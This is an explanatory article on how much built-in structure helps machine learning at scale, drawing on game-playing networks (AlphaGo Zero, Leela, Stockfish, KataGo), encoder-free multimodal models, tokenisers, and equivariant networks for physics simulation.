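Q is the average forecast so far after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries a move early if the network gives it a high probability, but keeps trying it only if the positions it leads to have good forecasts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path.

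After 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, the shares of visits form a new list of move probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they take account of what happens next. The program chooses a move using π, plays the game to the end and records the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises inaccurate predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those produced by the search, and the third penalises large values in the network's parameters θ.

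Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and forecasts a result of 0.2. The search visits them 320, 320 and 960 times, so π is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), which favours the move the network rated lowest. If the player wins, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is about 1.72. If p matched π exactly, the second term would fall to its minimum of about 0.95. Training moves p a small step toward π, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

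The network therefore learns to give immediately an answer that previously took 1,600 simulations. Its judgement comes from search, and the search's standard of right and wrong ultimately comes from the rules of the game. Training took 4.9 million games in the three-day run and 29 million in a later 40-day run with a larger network.

Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a beginner. It later discovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and came to prefer some variations they had not known. But it was slow to understand ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn. This may be partly because a convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points.

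### How strong is the network without the search?

Silver and colleagues also tested a player that chose the network's most probable move. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds per move, reached 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

The blog post *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which would put their rating somewhat below 3,700. By that rough comparison, the raw network was hundreds of points weaker than the best humans. It was nearly as strong as the first published version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using search.

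In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy the judgements of the chess engine Stockfish. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The transformer scores one move at a time, so it needs a separate pass for each legal move, typically 20 to 30 per position.

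The strongest networks for playing without search come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that began as a recreation of AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the project's 191-million-parameter network, Leela-CF, against DeepMind's transformer and an older convolutional Leela network. The paper fixed DeepMind's transformer at 2,299, its rating in the earlier tournament, so ratings from the two tournaments are roughly comparable.

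| Network | One pass per move chosen | One pass per legal move | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela T82 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's 270M transformer | not tested | 2,299 | not tested |
| Leela's older convolutional network | 2,096 | 2,168 | not tested |
| Leela-CF | 2,374 | 2,466 | not tested |

Ruoss and colleagues call T82 convolutional, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes it as a transformer. A transformer architecture would be consistent with T82's large lead over the older Leela network.

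These ratings come from games between programs. In fast games against people on Lichess, DeepMind's transformer reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level. When its top five moves all looked at least 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. Without this help, the network could keep switching between winning plans and never finish the game, because it had no memory of its previous moves. Memorised positions can't explain much of its skill, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in its test puzzles appeared in the training data.

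None of these tests shows a network to be superhuman in a single pass. Monroe and colleagues put the strongest human players at about 3,000 on typical rating scales and did not test Leela-CF against people. With only one pass per move, Leela-CF is 75 points stronger than DeepMind's transformer, but those points can't simply be added to the transformer's rating of 2,895 against people. The transformer was rated 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, about 600 points lower, so points on one scale don't translate into points on the other. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arose partly because people resign lost positions and partly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

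The contest also puts the network at a disadvantage, because a grandmaster with a few minutes on the clock still calculates variations. If people had to choose moves at a glance, their ratings would presumably fall, and the best networks would probably beat them. Chess networks may already have better intuition than people in that narrower sense, but a blitz rating can't establish it. With search, the networks undoubtedly play better than people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that its bots, starting without a rook, beat grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games.

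A single pass may also contain some calculation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues that T82 calculates future moves inside its layers, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override this look-ahead. Any such calculation must fit within a fixed number of layers, 15 in T82, so it is much more limited than a search that can continue as long as the clock allows.

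### Where hand-designed structure still helps

Unlike AlphaZero, Stockfish for years judged positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned. The formula was crude, but Stockfish made up for it by examining an enormous number of positions. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, which improved its play by about 90 Elo points, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. By the time they deleted the old formula in 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to a copy of the project's wiki, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*.

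The network still relies on elaborate, human-designed inputs. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), the original version described the board twice, once relative to each king. A typical input was "my king is on this square and an enemy knight is on that one". With 64 king squares and 641 possible entries for the other pieces, there were 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs for each king. An ordinary move changes only two or three of them, so the program can update its previous calculation with a few additions instead of starting again. The next layers are tiny, and Stockfish could still examine about 50 million positions a second with the network.

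Stockfish's developers have continued to add hand-designed inputs. Stockfish 18 introduced "threat inputs", which record pairs of pieces where one attacks the other's square. This took more than six months of work, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records a gain of 13.9 ± 1.9 points on one type of processor. Stockfish 19 removed some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. The release gained up to 44 points, but it also included better training, so not all of the gain came from the pawn inputs.

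Stockfish is good evidence that hand-designed inputs can be worth having, but weaker evidence that they produce better intuition. The inputs are useful largely because they let the network repeat a simple judgement with very little compute, and the search corrects many of the network's mistakes. The network also learns much of its judgement from Leela. Stockfish 18 trained on over 100 billion positions that Leela networks had evaluated, and for Stockfish 19 the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions.

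A better design can save much of the computation needed to train a Go program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source program that started from random play and used no human games, like DeepMind's AlphaZero. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, after the equivalent of about 1.4 years of computation on a single graphics processor. ELF OpenGo had needed about 74 years, roughly 50 times as much.

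Much of that saving came from methods that could help in other games. For example, KataGo searched quickly on most moves and thoroughly on about a quarter, so it finished more games without losing too many good examples of move choice. It also had layers that combined information from the whole board, because each convolution covers only a small area. But Wu found that inputs specific to Go also improved learning significantly.

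Another Go-specific addition made the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. A result of "lost" gives a network little information about which of its judgements was wrong. If it also learns that it misjudged the lower left corner, it can correct that mistake from fewer games. The extra prediction kept helping until the end of Wu's test runs, when the programs played at about human professional level. It teaches the network nothing about strategy that the rules don't already imply, but a person had to notice that the final score could be divided up by point.

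Leela's transformers provide the most direct test of structure in the network itself. In a convolutional network with a small filter, information from one corner of a chessboard needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner, though a bishop can cover that distance in one move. A transformer can connect the two squares immediately, but it has to learn which squares matter to each other. Leela's developers added a term to the attention weights:

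wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(Qxᵢ · Kxⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ)

The extra number bᵢⱼ makes square i give more or less weight to square j, whatever the rest of the formula gives. The first version learned a fixed 64 by 64 table of these numbers for each attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), this made a network play as if it were 50% larger. The second version recalculated the tables for each position, because distant squares matter less to each other when pawns block the board. This added another 50% in effective size but slowed the network by about 10%.

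Most of Leela's improvement in strength came from changes made after the switch to a transformer. Its first transformer was only 13 points stronger in a single pass than its best convolutional network, although it used less than half the computation. The next transformer, which had the recalculated tables and more attention heads, was 123 points stronger than the convolutional network. By early 2024, after further changes and a doubling in size, the lead was 270 points.

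Monroe and colleagues isolated the effect of the tables by training small networks of about 4 million parameters in the same way. A version that used only each square's row and column distance from the others was 40 ± 18 points stronger than a plain transformer, and one with the recalculated tables was 83 ± 18 points stronger than the plain transformer. A smaller network with the tables matched the plain one using about 60% of the computation. In the complete engine, with search, Leela-CF beat the older convolutional network by 105 to 112 points at three speeds, though that comparison also includes the switch to a transformer.

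Leela-CF also outplays DeepMind's plainer transformer with less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Part of this advantage may come from the training data rather than the chess-specific design, because Leela-CF learned from Leela's own searches while DeepMind's network learned from brief Stockfish analyses.

A saving of 40% is useful, but falling computing costs could provide the same gain later, as Sutton would expect. A test at one size also can't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks in larger networks. The designers also didn't program the moves of any piece into the tables. They gave the network a place to store relations between squares, and after training, most of the attention heads they examined matched the moves of a particular piece. Some matched imperfectly. In one position, a head treated f6 as reachable by a knight on d4, which is not a legal move.

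### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Programs like AlphaGo Zero, from whose success Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions, can be superhuman at Go and still misjudge some positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that beats KataGo even when KataGo's search makes 10 million visits per move. The attacking program was trained specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it wins by exploiting cyclic groups, which are groups of stones that form a ring. It gets KataGo to build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo judges the ring safe until it is too late to save it.

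One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Other programs therefore shared KataGo's weakness, and exploiting it did not require superhuman play, since people can count the empty points around a ring.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its training games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo then defended well against the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still beat it. One used a different trick, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search visits per move. More search by KataGo weakened this attack more than it weakened the attacks with rings. A human expert could copy these attacks too.

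Convolution was a plausible cause of the weakness, because the safety of a ring of stones (a cyclic group) depends on stones that may be far apart. So the researchers also tried a vision transformer, in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. New attackers still beat it with cyclic groups. This makes it more likely that the weakness comes from training. Large rings in danger are rare in ordinary self-play, so a program can win almost all its games with a rule for judging safety that fails on them.

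This is a serious failure of fidelity and transfer. The positions are legal, the rules of capture are simple, and KataGo had played millions of games, so its judgement could be superhuman on familiar positions even though it couldn't reliably tell whether a group was alive. Neither more search nor a more flexible architecture fixed this.

### Chess ideas that people had missed

A high rating shows that a program chooses good moves, but not whether it represents chess concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts inside AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal vectors, and found candidates by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. They kept the candidates that another network could learn from examples and that human games did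 not already explain well.

For each remaining concept, the researchers picked chess positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried others. All four did better after seeing AlphaZero's moves. The sample was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice, but these players had already spent most of their lives studying chess.

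The result is evidence that a network can learn useful representations that human experts lack, without anyone designing them. The grandmasters could learn the ideas once they saw examples, so the result does not show a difference in kind between AlphaZero's mind and ours. The method was also unlikely to find ideas that people could never learn, because it discarded any that were hard to teach even to another network.

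## Do models need a purpose-built encoder to see images or read text?

A chess network receives 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, so most of the work of perception has already been done. Even a small colour photograph is about 150,000 numbers, each of which means little on its own. Text reaches a computer as a long string of characters. For both images and text, engineers have traditionally put a specialised component in front of the general network, but recently they have been trying to remove it.

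### Convolution and the Vision Transformer

In the 2010s the standard design for vision was the convolutional network. Besides treating a shifted pattern as the same pattern, it assumes locality: each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3 pixels, because nearby pixels usually belong to the same thing. These two assumptions save a huge amount of learning. A black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a layer that connected each of them to every point of an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion weights. A 3 by 3 filter, with the same weights everywhere, needs nine. (Rotated patterns are another matter, and researchers have designed more specialised networks for them.)

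In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google dropped most of this structure in the Vision Transformer. It cuts the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies every list by the same learned matrix and passes the results to an almost standard transformer. The patches and the shared matrix are all that remains of convolution. The network must even learn from data which patches are neighbours.

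The better design depended on the amount of training data. With about 1.3 million images, convolutional networks were a few percentage points more accurate than transformers of similar size. With 14 million the difference had mostly disappeared, and with 300 million the transformers were more accurate. Welling's trade-off predicts this pattern for a constrained learner and a flexible one, and the result looked like further evidence for the bitter lesson.

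But in 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images and matched the performance of Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. So convolution did not limit performance as much as the earlier results suggested. Its assumptions are nearly true of photographs, and at that scale they seem to have made little difference. Both results are now of historical interest, because the leading models handle images and language together.

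### Two ways to join images to a language model

Developers usually train a visual encoder on a very large collection of captioned images, then attach it to a language model through a small adapter. Google's SigLIP 2 is a popular encoder of this kind. It is a Vision Transformer, so it is specialised much more by its training than by its design.

The alternative is to leave the encoder out. A single layer of multiplication turns raw image patches into vectors, which go into the same transformer as the words. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes NEO-ov, a model that handles single images, sets of images and video this way. Google's Gemma 4 12B also has no visual encoder.

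To find out which design is better when neither has a head start, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch. The models had between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters, meaning the ones a model uses for any given input. In most runs the training data was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix text with pictures, and 10% plain text. For both designs, the prediction error (the loss, L) fell as a power of the computation C:

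L ∝ C^(−0.0492) without an encoder, and L ∝ C^(−0.0494) with one

Ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%, with or without a purpose-built encoder. The encoder-free models were slightly better at small sizes, and they trained faster and used less memory.

Shukor and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned router sends each piece of input to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Some experts came to specialise in images and others in text without being assigned to either, especially in the first and last layers. General training had produced specialised parts, much as visual input produced orientation modules in the rewired ferrets. The models did worse when the researchers assigned experts by input type instead.

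Developers rarely start an encoder from scratch, though, because they can download a good one. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, gave half of their models a SigLIP 2 encoder that had already finished its own training. They built both versions at 11 sizes, from 1.1 to 44 billion parameters in total, with the same data. On plain text the two versions were almost indistinguishable. On text that accompanies images, the encoder-free models were worse at every budget the researchers tried, but they improved faster. The fitted law was

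L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

where E is a floor that neither version can get below and K is a constant. The exponent γ was 0.378 without the encoder and 0.300 with it. With ten times the computation, an encoder-free model covers about 58% of its remaining distance to the floor, and an encoder-based model about 50%.

If the curves continue in this way, they cross at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses in training. This is a forecast, because at the largest budget in the fit the encoder-free models still needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss. The forecast also assumes the encoder stays the same size, though a developer with more money could use a larger one. But it leaves out the computation originally used to train the encoder, and that omission favours the encoder.

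The benchmark scores are less encouraging than the curves. After about 100 billion training tokens, the largest encoder-free model in the comparison averaged 51.2 over eleven tests, while the matching model with an encoder averaged 57.7. On questions about scanned documents, they scored 57.0 and 68.9. Chen and colleagues expect the encoder-free models to catch up first on science diagrams, then on charts, and much later on documents, screenshots and photo captioning, which depend more on visual perception.

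In the encoder-free models, the early layers changed the image vectors heavily but processed words much as before, so they had become a sort of encoder. This took time to develop. In one model, the loss fell slowly and then dropped sharply, and over the same period its twelfth layer's attention to the image rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

### What the trained encoder adds

A falling loss can be misleading here, because a language model can guess much of a caption or an answer without the picture. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, found a simple way to separate the guessing from the seeing. They measured the loss on the same text three times: with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. Then

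L(grey) − L(real) = [L(grey) − L(shuffled)] + [L(shuffled) − L(real)]

The first bracket measures what the model gets from the contents of the patches, such as colours and textures, regardless of the order of the patches. The second measures what it gets from how the patches are arranged, which Ge and colleagues call layout information. Reading a word in a picture needs layout information because the letters have to be in order.

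For document images, a model with 323 million parameters had these losses after 40 billion tokens:

| Image given to the model | No encoder | With a trained SigLIP 2 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 1.62 | 1.75 |
| Real patches, shuffled | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Real image | 1.52 | 0.92 |

With the real image, the encoder lowered the loss by 0.60, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 1.8 times as much probability. The encoder gave no advantage when the image patches were shuffled. When the answer contained digits that the model had to read off a document, seeing the image raised its accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 or 3 percentage points without it. The encoder-free model could hardly read documents, although it had become much better at predicting text about them.

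Ge and colleagues then tested whether the encoder's design or its training was responsible. They gave a smaller model a copy of the encoder's architecture with random weights and trained it along with the rest of the model. After 8 billion tokens, this model scored 0.007 on extracting layout information from documents, compared with 0.018 for a model with no encoder and 0.47 for one with a trained encoder. This was a short run, and the copied architecture might have helped with longer training. Still, the result helps explain why the two scaling studies differed. Shukor and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch and found no advantage, while Chen and colleagues used encoders that were already trained and found one.

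A general network can get that experience through its own training. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B and two other public encoder-free models score between 0.53 and 0.76 for layout information, while recent models with encoders score between 0.65 and 0.82. Mono-InternVL, one of the encoder-free models, rose from 0.27 after the first stage of training to 0.72 in its final version. Within the Gemma 4 family, a model with an encoder still leads the encoder-free one by 0.20, although the two also differ in size. Some encoder-free models have also had indirect help, because their developers trained them to imitate the features of an existing encoder. With that reservation, general learning can replace the encoder's design, but the network still has to learn what the encoder learned, which takes a great deal of data.

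### Tokenisers do a similar job for text

Language models have a front end of their own, the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces before the network receives it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single bytes, which for English means single letters, finds the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. Given "low, lower, lowest", it would join l to o and then lo to w, so all three words share the token "low". The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 entries and covers about 4.57 bytes of English per token, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026). The network therefore processes less than a quarter as many positions as it would if it read single bytes.

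Nobody writes the merges by hand, so a tokeniser contains less human knowledge than a formula about rooks. But *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) points out that engineers finalise the tokeniser before they train the language model, which can't revise it. A model that receives "lowest" as two tokens has no direct access to its six letters and has to learn the spelling separately. Engineers face similar choices outside language, such as how to divide a planet's coordinates for a model that predicts orbits.

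Feeding in raw bytes solves the spelling problem but makes the input more than four times as long. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) shortens it by grouping bytes into patches of varying length. A small language model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch begins where uncertainty is high, typically at the start of a word. A large transformer then works on the patches. At up to 8 billion parameters, this design performed as well as Llama 3's for the same training computation, and it could use up to 50% less computation to run.

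The small model that places the boundaries is still a separate part, trained in advance. H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, learns the boundaries together with everything else. It compares a vector for each byte with one for the byte before it, and starts a new chunk with probability

p = ½ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they point the same way, p is 0 and the chunk continues. If they point in opposite directions, p is 1. With equal data and computation, H-Net did better than a transformer with BPE, and a version with two levels of chunks matched a BPE model twice its size. Its advantage was larger for Chinese, program code and DNA, where BPE's merges are less natural than they are for English.

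More recent comparisons of simpler byte models are less favourable. In *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026), byte models that predict text from left to right at first perform worse than BPE models at equal computation and come close only at around 10²² operations. Byte models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a text did not reliably improve even with four times as many parameters. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* compared two models of 350 million parameters trained on the same ten billion bytes. The byte model was better at manipulating characters, while the BPE model was better at recalling facts and on two multiple-choice tests. The two tied on the remaining tests. *Byte Language Models* (2026) keeps every byte separate through the whole network and uses sparse experts to limit the computation.

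A network that learns its own segmentation can overtake one with a fixed tokeniser at equal computation, at least in its inventors' tests, but just removing the tokeniser has not given a clear win. H-Net is still partly hand-designed. Its inventors decided that text should have levels, and the network learns where the pieces begin. This approach is close to what Sutton calls a meta-method.

### Where perception still fails

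Models can learn to see without a purpose-built encoder, but even the best ones still make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, for example how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on repeated attempts.

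Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, but the models were still wrong about twice as often on those questions as on text-only ones. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so models misread ordinary pictures less often than the exam results suggest.

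Extra reasoning before answering helped far less with vision than with text and symbols, as we would expect if the mistake happens before the reasoning starts. If a model's representation of a picture leaves out the steam above a mug, longer reasoning won't add it. Inspecting the picture again doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images and could use tools to inspect them an unlimited number of times, but the best score was 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

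Some tests target these weaknesses, and people can score far higher on them than models do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models in July 2026, solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Those models already have successors, but counting remains hard. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that for 61.8% of its counting questions, none of eight models found the answer in any of three attempts.

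Other failures involve things that a picture implies but doesn't quite show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models to perception, 41% to missed inferences about something unseen, and only 5% to faulty logic. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), three leading models said on every attempt that two more books would not fit on a library shelf that had gaps in it.

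Models can do well on some spatial tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions about relations such as which object is closer, while people scored 87.2%. On questions about what lies within a given distance, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. These margins are rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, the models had no built-in geometry and no three-dimensional input. People mostly went wrong by failing to update the scene after an imagined movement.

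Skill in one modality does not necessarily carry over to another. Kelly and colleagues contrast the miscounted mugs with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Skill also varies within vision. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright on 11 of the 21 abilities in *HumanSightBench* but perceives colour less well than Qwen-3.8-Max. A machine may therefore have an excellent native sense for one subject and a poor one for another, even when the same general architecture learned both.

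### Is the encoder, the data or the training goal to blame?

The encoder's design is the least likely cause. Ge and colleagues found similar amounts of layout information in public models with and without a purpose-built encoder, and much of the error disappears as models grow. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error of five series of models and extrapolated them to unlimited model size and unlimited image tokens. For perception, 72% of the curves fell to almost zero, while 20% levelled off at an error of 20% or more. For tasks that needed reasoning, 33% levelled off that high. Each curve averages over a group of questions, so it can fall almost to zero even if no model ever gets a few of those questions right.

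The choice of training data has a large effect. When Ge and colleagues trained a small model with captioned images as its only pictures, its layout information rose from under 0.2 to 0.33 on captions but fell from 0.04 to zero on documents, so describing photographs did not teach it to read. Showing a model the same documents about twice as often didn't help it to read either. The public models that can read most likely needed the variety in their training data, which included at least several hundred million images with text, compared with fewer than 20 million samples in these experiments.

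The training goal probably matters too. These models learn by predicting text, so an image affects their training only when it makes the next word easier to predict. A caption that mentions "some mugs of coffee" doesn't train a model to count the mugs or check each one for steam. In the experiments on documents, the encoder-free model's loss fell by 0.83 during training, but replacing the image with a grey one never raised it by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement was in predicting text without the image's help. In another pair of runs, Ge and colleagues changed only the number of examples the model processed between updates. The overall losses were almost the same, at 1.432 and 1.433, but one model had 0.27 of layout information on captions and the other had 0.20. Two models can therefore be equally good at their training task and differ in how well they see. Nobody has run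 such controlled experiments on a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, so it is still unknown how much of its miscounting comes from the data and how much from the training goal.

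## Does building in symmetry still help when data and computation are plentiful?

Symmetry seems the kind of built-in knowledge most likely to be an exception to the bitter lesson, because the symmetries of physics, unlike chess rules of thumb, can be exact. Even so, some prominent scientific models, including the protein-structure system AlphaFold 3, no longer build in equivariance and instead use plain networks trained on randomly rotated examples.

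Most researchers agree that built-in symmetry helps when data is scarce, but they disagree about how much it helps when data and computation are plentiful. Two careful studies reached different conclusions about whether the advantage stays constant or grows with scale. Other groups have built plain networks that match or beat equivariant networks, which have symmetry built in.

### What a symmetry saves in theory

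The lamp in the earlier example could depend on its two switches in 16 possible ways. If the switches are interchangeable, "left on, right off" and "left off, right on" give the same result. That leaves only 2³ = 8 possible rules, and a person who has tried both on, both off and one of the mixed settings already knows the result of the other.

A standard theorem of learning theory turns this into a number of examples. Suppose the true rule is one of H candidates, and a learner picks any candidate that fits n randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

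n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This holds because the chance that a candidate that is wrong more often than ε fits all n examples is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so less than e^(−εn). There are at most H such candidates, so the chance that at least one of them fits all n examples is at most H·e^(−εn). The condition on n keeps this at or below δ.

If there are K possible inputs and each has a yes-or-no answer, then H = 2^K, and ln H is about 0.69K. If a symmetry divides the inputs into groups of m that share an answer, there are only K/m answers to choose, so ln H falls to about 0.69K/m. Most Go positions, for example, have eight versions that differ only by a rotation or reflection of the board. A learner with this symmetry built in needs about an eighth as many examples for the same guarantee.

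The theorem covers data but not computation. An unconstrained learner can get the same guarantee through data augmentation, because eight copies of each example give it the answers for the same groups, but it must then process eight times as many examples. The theorem also assumes that every candidate rule is equally plausible, whereas real networks favor some rules over others. It explains why symmetry should help, but only experiments can show how much it still helps at large scale.

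### A constant advantage or a growing one

For a given network design, the loss usually falls with training computation C roughly as

L = F · C^(−γ)

where F is the prefactor and γ is the exponent. Suppose two designs share an exponent of 0.25 and one has half the prefactor. Its loss is half the other's at every budget, and the other always needs 2^(1/0.25) = 16 times as much computation to catch up. A better exponent is eventually worth more. If two designs start with equal losses and have exponents of 0.25 and 0.5, a ten-thousandfold increase in computation cuts the first one's loss to a tenth and the second one's to a hundredth.

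In Sutton's account of AI history, the design with built-in knowledge starts ahead but has the lower exponent, so the general design eventually overtakes it. A constant advantage doesn't fit that account. Cheaper computation would let a plain network reach the loss an equivariant one reached a few years earlier, but the equivariant network would benefit too and stay ahead.

### Half the loss on colliding objects

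*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem with an exact symmetry and practically unlimited data. In each simulated scene, three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Small triangles cover the surface of each object, about 5,500 in an average scene. The network receives the triangles' positions at two moments and predicts where every corner will be a moment later.

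One network was a standard transformer with a token for each triangle. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar layout but also works with groups of 16 numbers that can stand for points, directions or rotations. It combines these groups only in ways that keep its output consistent when the input is rotated, shifted or reflected. The plain transformer also had some structure built in. Like the other network, it ignored the order of the triangles, reserved half of its attention heads for triangles of the same object, and moved each object as a rigid whole.

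At budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the plain one. The fitted laws were

L = 1.03 · C^(−0.268) for the plain network, and L = 0.14 · C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one

According to these fits, the plain network would need about nine times as much computation to match the loss that the equivariant network reached with 10¹⁹ operations.

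To study the effect of data, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different examples. When the datasets were small and the networks trained on them thousands of times, the plain network did far worse than the equivariant one, but randomly rotating and shifting its examples closed the gap. When there was enough data to use each example only once, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network was still ahead. A shortage of data can't easily explain that advantage. The equivariant network learned more from each operation, perhaps because a network that starts with fewer candidate functions needs fewer steps to find a good one.

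At small compute budgets, the best equivariant network was much smaller than the best plain one, but its ideal size grew faster with the budget C, as C^0.68 compared with C^0.29. Brehmer and colleagues suggest as one explanation that a few geometric features are enough to describe an object in free flight, while detecting collisions precisely takes a lot of ordinary computation. If so, the built-in geometry quickly handles free flight but helps less with collisions, which are the harder part of the problem.

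In the fits, the advantage shrinks slightly, from a factor of 2.3 at 10¹⁶ operations to 1.8 at 10¹⁹. If both curves continued, they would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, where C^0.032 = 1.03/0.14. That is a hundred million times the computation used in the largest experiment, and about a hundred times that used to train the largest language models when the study came out.

The data can't support such a forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.213 to 0.284 for the plain network and 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant network. The two exponents could easily be equal, in which case the curves would never meet, or the equivariant network's could be higher. Even rounding matters, because a difference of 0.031 or 0.033 instead of 0.032 would move the crossing to about 10²⁸ or 10²⁶. The study does support a roughly constant advantage over a thousandfold range of computation.

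### Why equivariant networks run slowly

Operation counts make the equivariant network look faster than it is. In these experiments, two networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, partly because the equivariant one used the hardware less efficiently. On today's chips, that difference could cancel out a ninefold saving in operations.

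The constraint causes the slowness. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix and then applies a simple function to each number, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. An equivariant layer can't apply such a function to each component of a vector, because rotating the vector before the function can give a different result from rotating it after. For example, replacing negatives with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter-turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). Turning first gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged. Designers therefore restrict vectors to operations that are compatible with rotation, such as adding them, rescaling them and taking their dot products.

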